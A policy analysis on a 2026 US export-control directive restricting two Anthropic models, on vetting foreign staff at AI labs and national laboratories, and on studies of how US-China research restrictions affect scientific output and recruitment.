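On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or releasing them to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign persons in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that many of Anthropic's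 employees were foreign nationals.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Its foreign employees lost access as well.

The government seemed concerned about misuse of the models, not disloyal employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Such a bypass might let users find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

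The Commerce Department responded to the security flaw under export law, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, so its response restricted foreign staff. But if the bypass was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one.

The law firm Mayer Brown considered the action unprecedented. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. One of the two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the license requirement applied equally to Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada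 sued to overturn it.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's employees with green cards were covered. The deemed export rule exempts them, but Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national".

On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners and their foreign staff from the requirement, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 he lifted it for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement had therefore barred foreign employees from Mythos 5 for two weeks and perhaps from Fable 5 for 18 days.

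### Federal help with vetting

On June 5, a week before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that seemed to take the opposite approach. It directed the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The help could include threat intelligence, stronger data center security and "assisting with personnel vetting". The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to develop the partnerships.

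Government help with vetting would be especially useful for foreign employees, whose history a company may struggle to check. A government that planned to exclude these employees would have less reason to offer that help.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel, reports that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of US laboratories from the most advanced ("frontier") models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order on AI in early June. The letter to Anthropic revived worry about such a ban, as the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* indicates. Khawam and Schnabel note that the department lifted the restriction only for those two models and could impose a similar one on another company.

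Meanwhile, the companies had been recruiting more people from abroad. Anthropic's certified applications for H-1B workers rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63, according to a June article in Business Today (2026). These figures count applications, not people who started work, but they suggest that both companies expected to keep using foreign staff.

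### Four ways to limit the risk from employees

| Approach | Who would lose access | Would it have stopped Ding? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by nationality | All citizens of the chosen countries | Yes | Disloyal US citizens and hackers |
| Security clearances | Almost everyone without US citizenship | Yes, because he was a Chinese citizen | Cleared employees who turn disloyal |
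| Risk-based vetting | People whose foreign ties worry reviewers | Possibly, if the company repeated it after hiring | Well-hidden ties |
| Limits on every employee | Nobody completely | Possibly, if they covered technical documents | Knowledge in people's heads |

Excluding researchers by nationality is the simplest of these measures, and the case for it is the same as at the laboratories. How much it would set back AI research depends on how much of the work Chinese citizens do.

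In its August 2026 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence favored giving leading AI researchers faster clearances, or one-time access to classified information, which would let officials warn them about specific threats. Requiring a clearance for work on advanced models, by contrast, would shut out a British engineer with a green card as well as a newly arrived Chinese one.

Khawam and Schnabel prefer to match vetting to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restricted-party lists. People who question unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy raw weights or disable safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

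The review of contacts would follow an existing State Department rule for military technology. Under that rule, reviewers look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business ties and other signs that someone might divert technology. Such a review should catch a tie like Ding's startup, though he would have had reason to hide it. Family visits and calls can also show up as regular travel and continuing contact, so reviewers would need to give more weight to conduct than to family ties.

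State law complicates this kind of vetting. In California, where most leading AI companies are based, an employer that buys an investigative report on a job candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works to counter economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not hand a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that federal agencies could keep the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but a rejected employee might never learn which fact to dispute.

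Vetting does not replace export licenses. Some exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each Chinese national needs a separate license application and must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Because the State Department refuses these licenses for military technology, Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model. Those employees could still use the model for other work.

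A company can also restrict access for all employees, whatever their nationality. It can let researchers run a model without letting them copy it, require two people to approve any transfer of the weights, and limit how fast data can leave its servers. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying them off the servers would take about 23 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

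The same limit would barely slow someone like Ding. If his 2,000 pages came to 100 megabytes, he could transfer them out in under two minutes. Protecting documents requires narrower permissions and good monitoring of unusual copying, which slow ordinary work because engineers often need to read one another's designs.

Khawam and Schnabel also recommend that companies log employees' prompts to internal AI models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

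### Where leading AI researchers come from

Noncitizens and immigrants do much of American AI research. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Kraus writes that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from other countries, but this figure seems to cover researchers worldwide.

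The Chinese share is less certain. According to Khawam and Schnabel, the think tank MacroPolo found in its talent tracker that 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had studied in China as undergraduates, and that 72 percent of Chinese-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions. If both figures described the same group, Chinese-educated researchers outside the United States would make up only about 11 percent of authors, which is hard to believe given how many strong AI laboratories China has. The 72 percent figure is probably too high or describes a narrower group.

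None of these figures measures citizenship. Someone who studied in Beijing may since have become an American citizen, in which case a ban on Chinese citizens would not affect them. The companies do not publish how many of their employees a ban would remove.

Most foreign researchers have stayed in the United States. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that 87 percent of international students who completed computer science doctorates in 2017 intended to remain in the country. It also cites research showing that at least 65 percent of each year's international science and engineering PhDs since 2000 had stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did.

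A ban in 2019 would have excluded all 100 researchers to prevent 13 from leaving later, and leaving is not evidence of theft. The result may not hold for current graduates, because Chinese companies have become much more attractive employers since 2019.

The Institute for Progress wants the government to recruit more actively, including from Chinese AI laboratories. It calls the idea "Project Paperclip 2.0", named for the program that brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War. Hiring a leading engineer away from a Chinese laboratory would give an American laboratory that engineer's skills and deprive a rival of them. But these recruits are also the people who most need careful vetting, and the plan makes little sense if Congress bars them from the work when they arrive.

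### Joint papers with Chinese researchers

The United States and China both appear to produce more impactful AI research when they collaborate than when either works without the other. Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues (2024) found this in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study for the journal *Scientific Reports*. They examined more than 5 million AI papers and 350,000 scientists, and matched joint papers with otherwise similar ones. Joint papers were still relatively rare.

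This is a good reason to keep open AI research open, but it does not show which side gained more. Two strong researchers may also choose to work together on an idea that would have done well anyway, and matching cannot fully correct for this. The study provides little evidence about secret work at companies, since that does not appear in papers. It applies best to fundamental research at universities and at the national laboratories' science facilities.

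### How much personnel rules could protect

Chinese developers are close behind even without access to American laboratories. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

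Kraus argues that a country so close behind can gain only a limited amount by copying. He points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that performed well with fairly modest computing power, largely because of its talented staff. Research from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China. American hiring rules would not have affected them.

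But the gap could be short because copying is already easy. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Kimi's maker Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several reasons. If the official is right, stopping distillation would widen the gap and make the remaining secrets more valuable.

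Personnel rules would not stop distillation, because the people who do it are customers. Companies can check who opens accounts, limit how much each account uses and look for groups of accounts that send similar prompts. The partnerships under NSPM-11 are meant to help with this. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also wants the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to gather information from companies about attempts to extract their models' abilities.

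Hiring rules also do not prevent access through rented American computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Personnel rules could protect much more before a model's release than after it. Internal models are typically more capable than public ones, and outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot use. Suppose a company tests a model for four months before releasing it, and Chinese developers match it three months after the release. A thief who copied the weights on the first day of testing would give those developers the model seven months early. Careful vetting and strict technical limits are easiest to justify for the few employees who could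 copy the weights, whatever their nationality.

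## What restrictions do to scientific output and recruitment

After 2018, US life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published almost as many papers as before, but those papers drew about 10 percent fewer citations than expected based on a comparison group. Chinese students also became less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. Nearly all the evidence comes from universities rather than the national laboratories. It mostly concerns the investigations and political tension of 2016 to 2021, because the newer bans are too recent for their effects to appear in publication records.

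### Fewer joint papers

*Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) found that papers with authors in both the United States and China fell from 2.71 percent of the world's papers in 2019 to 2.36 percent in 2021. Because the pandemic disrupted research in those years, the study also looked at joint papers by Chinese and European authors. Their share of the world total kept growing, which suggests that the pandemic was not the main cause of the decline in US-China papers.

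A falling share of international papers can mislead because China publishes far more than it used to. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, counted about 604,000 Chinese papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. About 140,000 of the 2018 papers and 230,000 of the 2025 papers had at least one author from outside China. The international share fell from 23 to 18 percent even though the number of international papers grew by more than 60 percent.

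The share fell least in fields with military uses. Between 2018 and 2022 it dropped by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 points in psychology. Wagner argues that restrictions mostly ended partnerships that posed little security risk. But her figures combine China's partners in every country, so a Chinese engineer who replaced an American partner with a German one would not change the share. She also acknowledges that her method cannot attribute any change to a particular policy.

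*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that US-Chinese collaboration on technical research peaked in 2019 after decades of growth, and that security policies are having an effect. This is compatible with Wagner's figures if Chinese engineers lost American partners but found others.

Wagner also saw signs that authors had changed their wording. Between 2014–2017 and 2019–2023, the word "jamming" became half as common in a sample of computer science papers with Chinese affiliations, while its use worldwide rose almost fivefold. But "drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers, so authors were not avoiding every military-sounding term. If the pattern holds in a larger sample, officials who screen research by keyword could miss some relevant papers.

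None of these counts shows whether science got worse. If a chemist in Ohio and a chemist in Wuhan each publish a paper alone instead of one together, the number of joint papers falls by one and the total rises by one. Measuring the effect on research requires following the scientists themselves.

### One comparison, step by step

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines life scientists. It treats 2019 as the first affected year because the NIH began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in August 2018.

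Jia and colleagues identified 35,140 scientists at US institutions who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. They compared them with 78,086 scientists who had published with partners in other foreign countries but not with anyone in China through 2018. The table gives the average number of citations to the papers each scientist published in a year.

| | Scientists with Chinese partners | Comparison group |
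|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2015 to 2018 | 383.8 citations | 114.0 citations |
| Papers from 2019 to 2021 | 147.4 citations | 47.9 citations |
| Later figure as a share of the earlier one | 38.4 percent | 42.0 percent |

Citations fell steeply in both groups because newer papers had less time to be cited. If the scientists with Chinese partners had kept 42.0 percent of their earlier citations, as the comparison group did, their later papers would have received 161 citations a year. They received 147, about 9 percent fewer. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the changes in each group rather than their starting levels.

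Jia and colleagues estimated the decline at about 10 percent, after adjusting for each scientist's earlier output and whether they were likely to be of Asian heritage. The number of papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, fell by only about 2 percent.

The comparison removes any harm the pandemic did equally to both groups, but China's strict pandemic controls could have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more. But the decline began in 2019, was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, and remained when papers about COVID were left out. The pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could have added to the losses in 2020 and 2021.

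The two groups followed similar trends until 2018 and then diverged. This sudden break fits the political events of that year better than it fits China's own rise. Chinese scientists with better laboratories at home may need American partners less, but that change had been under way for years and should have produced a gradual decline. The study cannot separate the effects of the NIH investigations from those of the China Initiative or new visa limits, which began the same year.

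The study's main weakness is that citations can fall because the research is worse or because other researchers' citing habits have changed. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of references in Chinese publications that went to US papers fell by 4 to 7 percent after 2016, and by 10 to 12 percent for references to recent papers. American scientists with Chinese partners probably have more Chinese readers than most, so some of the drop in their citations may come from those readers citing US papers less.

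Interviews by Jia and colleagues suggest that some of the harm was real. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed had relied on equipment and laboratories in China. The NIH had suspended two scientists' funding for several years, and one of the two had nearly closed their laboratory. Others had dropped Chinese projects because a reporting mistake might lead to an investigation. Most of the 12 had ties to China, so their experience is not typical of American scientists.

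### Losses in China

Researchers in China also lost ground. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had relied heavily on US co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones. Both groups benefited from the growth of Chinese science, so comparing them is the better way to separate the effect of US policy from China's rise.

The researchers with American ties received 6 percent fewer citations and published about 9 percent fewer papers in leading journals. They found new co-authors as often as before, but the average quality of their co-authors declined. Aghion and colleagues left out anyone who had worked with both Americans and Europeans. The excluded researchers were more productive on average, so the results may not apply to many of China's best scientists.

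Aghion and colleagues also roughly estimate that, without the 2018 restrictions, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. They call the overall effect modest because China's output kept rising, but it would still mean a loss of one in six papers in leading journals. The estimate extrapolates from the affected researchers to the whole country, so it is less reliable than the direct comparison.

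China may have lost more than the United States. The losses per researcher were similar, but about 146,000 researchers in China had American partners in 2018, compared with 99,000 American researchers with Chinese partners. Losses in cancer research harm patients in both countries, although someone who wants to slow China's progress could see its larger loss as a success.

### Less federal money and new research topics

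Some scientists responded by changing what they studied. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 whose foreign partners were elsewhere. The study covered science and engineering, not just medicine, and matched the groups on earlier funding, output and career stage.

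After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5 percent less federal research money a year than the comparison group. The drop in their total funding was smaller, at 10.8 percent, and not statistically significant. The records cover awarded grants but not applications, so the study cannot show whether reviewers turned these scientists down or the scientists stopped applying.

Li and colleagues measured changes of topic by comparing the journals each scientist cited in new papers with those cited in older ones. Scientists with Chinese partners moved further from their old subjects. Those who changed topics lost less money than those who did not. Adaptable scientists may be better at winning grants anyway, so this does not prove that switching protected them.

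Switching did not help people of Asian descent, early-career scientists or those in the fields with the most departures. These fields included particle physics and nanotechnology, which the national laboratories work on.

The study gives the example of Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose prosecution collapsed. He moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. A count of papers would not show this as a loss, even though the United States badly wants semiconductor research.

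By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese partners were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others. Li and colleagues counted people as having stopped after three years without a paper. Some of those who stopped may have taken jobs in industry, so the difference does not show how many left science.

### Students and careers

Flynn and colleagues used online CVs and publication records to follow students and scientists, with a different comparison group for each question.

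| Group | Comparison group | Change after 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese graduate students | Other graduate students | 15 percent less likely to attend a US doctoral program |
| Ethnically Chinese graduates of US programs | Other graduates of US programs | 4 percent less likely to stay in the United States |
| Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States | Similar scientists of other ethnicities | 2 to 6 percent less output; rate of stopping publication up 7 percent |
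| Scientists in China who relied on US research | Similar scientists in China who relied on UK research | No significant change in number of papers |

Students who stayed away from the United States, or left after graduating, became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. US allies may therefore have gained much of the talent the United States lost. The effect also extended to ethnically Chinese students from outside China. No visa rule at the time singled them out, so Flynn and colleagues attribute part of the decline to hostility toward Chinese people.

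The study infers ethnicity from names. It dates the start of the tensions to 2016, before most of the restrictions existed, so it measures the effect of the whole deterioration in relations, including campaign speeches, rather than the effect of security rules alone.

Recruitment has fallen further since then. The Washington Examiner reported that the US issued 46 percent fewer student visas to Chinese applicants from May to August 2025 than in the same months of 2017. The earlier figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that about three-fifths of that drop came in the final year.

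AAU's *Policy actions against international students* (2026) reports that new international enrollment from all countries fell 17 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, and graduate enrollment fell 12 percent. Travel bans and new limits on work visas began in the same period, so research security measures can account for only part of the decline.

### Fear and thoughts of leaving

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of this last group feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms, which may help explain the funding losses that Li and colleagues found.

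The survey probably overstates the problem. Xie and colleagues conducted it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, and their sample was not random. They warn that the selection of respondents and a tendency to give expected answers could both have exaggerated the effect. Respondents also had other reasons for feeling unsafe, and chose anti-Asian violence almost as often as government investigations.

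Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Using publication records, Xie and colleagues found that the number of early-career scientists returning to China each year had reached four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that baseline by 2021 in most fields. But returns of early-career life scientists slowed, even though the NIH investigations were aimed at their field. Returns had been growing long before 2018, and the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many people the investigations drove out.

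### A simulation of lost patents

Another way to estimate the harm from restrictions is to model how much American inventors depend on foreign science. Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, traced citation chains from 360,419 NSF-funded papers to the patents that eventually built on them. Authors outside the United States wrote 56 percent of the papers in the middle of these chains.

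Esposito then deleted citations that crossed the US border, to represent barriers to the movement of knowledge. Deleting half of them left 11 percent fewer chains ending in an American patent, and deleting all of them left 16 percent fewer. But deleting only one in 10 slightly increased the American total, because some chains that had ended in foreign patents led to American ones instead.

The simulation models isolation from the whole world, which is much more severe than a ban on certain Chinese partners. American engineers can still read and cite a Chinese paper after their laboratory stops working with its authors. The simulation is therefore a better argument against cutting off foreign science in general than against any of the restrictions now in force.

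### What the laboratories have disclosed

The national laboratories have published very little about the harm restrictions do to their research and recruitment. There appears to be no public count of people who left because of the 2025 ban, jobs that stayed empty or experiments that were abandoned. Such losses may have gone unreported.

The share of foreign staff is hard to establish. The 2,100 Chinese nationals employed at the laboratories in fiscal 2025 are less than 2 percent of the 130,000 people who work for the Energy Department and its contractors. Their share of research staff must be higher, since that total includes guards, builders and office workers. If the senators' figure of 5,000 uses of shared facilities by Chinese nationals was counted in the same way as the Office of Science's total of nearly 39,000 users, Chinese nationals make up roughly 13 percent of users.

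Before the ban took effect in April 2025, a few laboratory directors said how many foreign nationals their laboratories had, AIP reported. Los Alamos had about 100 people from the four countries subject to the ban, and Lawrence Livermore had about 60 Chinese citizens without green cards. Argonne had almost 1,000 foreign nationals, including a few hundred Chinese citizens, and Idaho had 50 Chinese nationals, but the ban does not cover either of those two laboratories.

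These figures suggest that the ban affected far fewer employees than the "close to a thousand" that Geraldine Richmond had guessed. Sandia, the third national security laboratory, would have needed more than 800 affected employees for the total to reach her estimate. The director of Los Alamos said the number there was already "coming down" before the deadline. That could mean dismissals, transfers or new green cards, which would have very different consequences.

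There is direct evidence of lost access at one user facility, the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center (LANSCE). Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community* that it would withdraw access from citizens of the four countries, even those it had already approved. The decision covered both physical and remote access, although the statute does not mention remote use. The laboratory did not say how many experiments this would interrupt.

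Restrictions can also harm security. According to AIP, the Biden administration objected to an earlier House version of the ban because it would limit contact with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The final law's exemptions for inspectors and certain international exchanges address part of that objection.

The university studies are only a rough guide to how restrictions affect the laboratories. Laboratory scientists can often rely on long-term federal programs, so restrictions may affect them less than professors who have to win grants. But a laboratory cannot easily replace someone who knows how to run a rare instrument, and a nationality ban removes people outright instead of making them cautious.

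### What a cost-benefit estimate would need

Some former Los Alamos scientists went on to work on Chinese weapons research, so preventing some collaborations may have kept useful know-how from China's military. In discussing the research by Jia and colleagues, CSIS accepts that reducing Chinese access may be desirable for national security whatever the wider effects. None of the studies described here measured these security gains or counted thefts prevented.

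A full estimate for any restriction would need at least six terms:

yearly net benefit = (*t* × *h*) + *m* − (*r* + *p* + *a*)

| Term | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *t*: thefts prevented each year | A handful of public laboratory cases | Undetected thefts, and the share a restriction would stop |
| *h*: average harm from a theft | National estimates that include counterfeit goods | Any estimate for laboratory research |
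| *m*: military value of know-how kept from a rival by ending lawful work | Careers of individual scientists | What they could have learned only in the United States |
| *r*: research lost by scientists who stay | Falls in citations and funding at universities | The value in dollars, and any figures for the laboratories |
| *p*: loss from people who leave or never come | Student numbers, CVs and surveys | How many the restriction itself drove away, and where they went |
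| *a*: administration and delay | Waiting times and some agency budgets | Staff time and canceled visits |

The value of *m* could be negative if a restriction pushed a skilled scientist into a Chinese weapons program. The laboratories could supply much of the missing information about the harm restrictions do by reporting vacancies, rejected job offers and interrupted experiments. The number of thefts prevented is much harder to determine because prevented thefts leave no record.

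Even without that number, officials could work out how many thefts a restriction would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose a ban removed all 2,100 Chinese employees, and losing their research and replacing them cost $200,000 per person each year, or $420 million in total. If the average theft did $100 million of harm, and *m* was zero, the ban would have to prevent more than four thefts a year to be worthwhile. If the average theft did $10 billion of harm, preventing one every 24 years would nearly be enough.

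These dollar figures are invented, but they show why a ban could be worthwhile at a laboratory that designs warheads and not at an open user facility.
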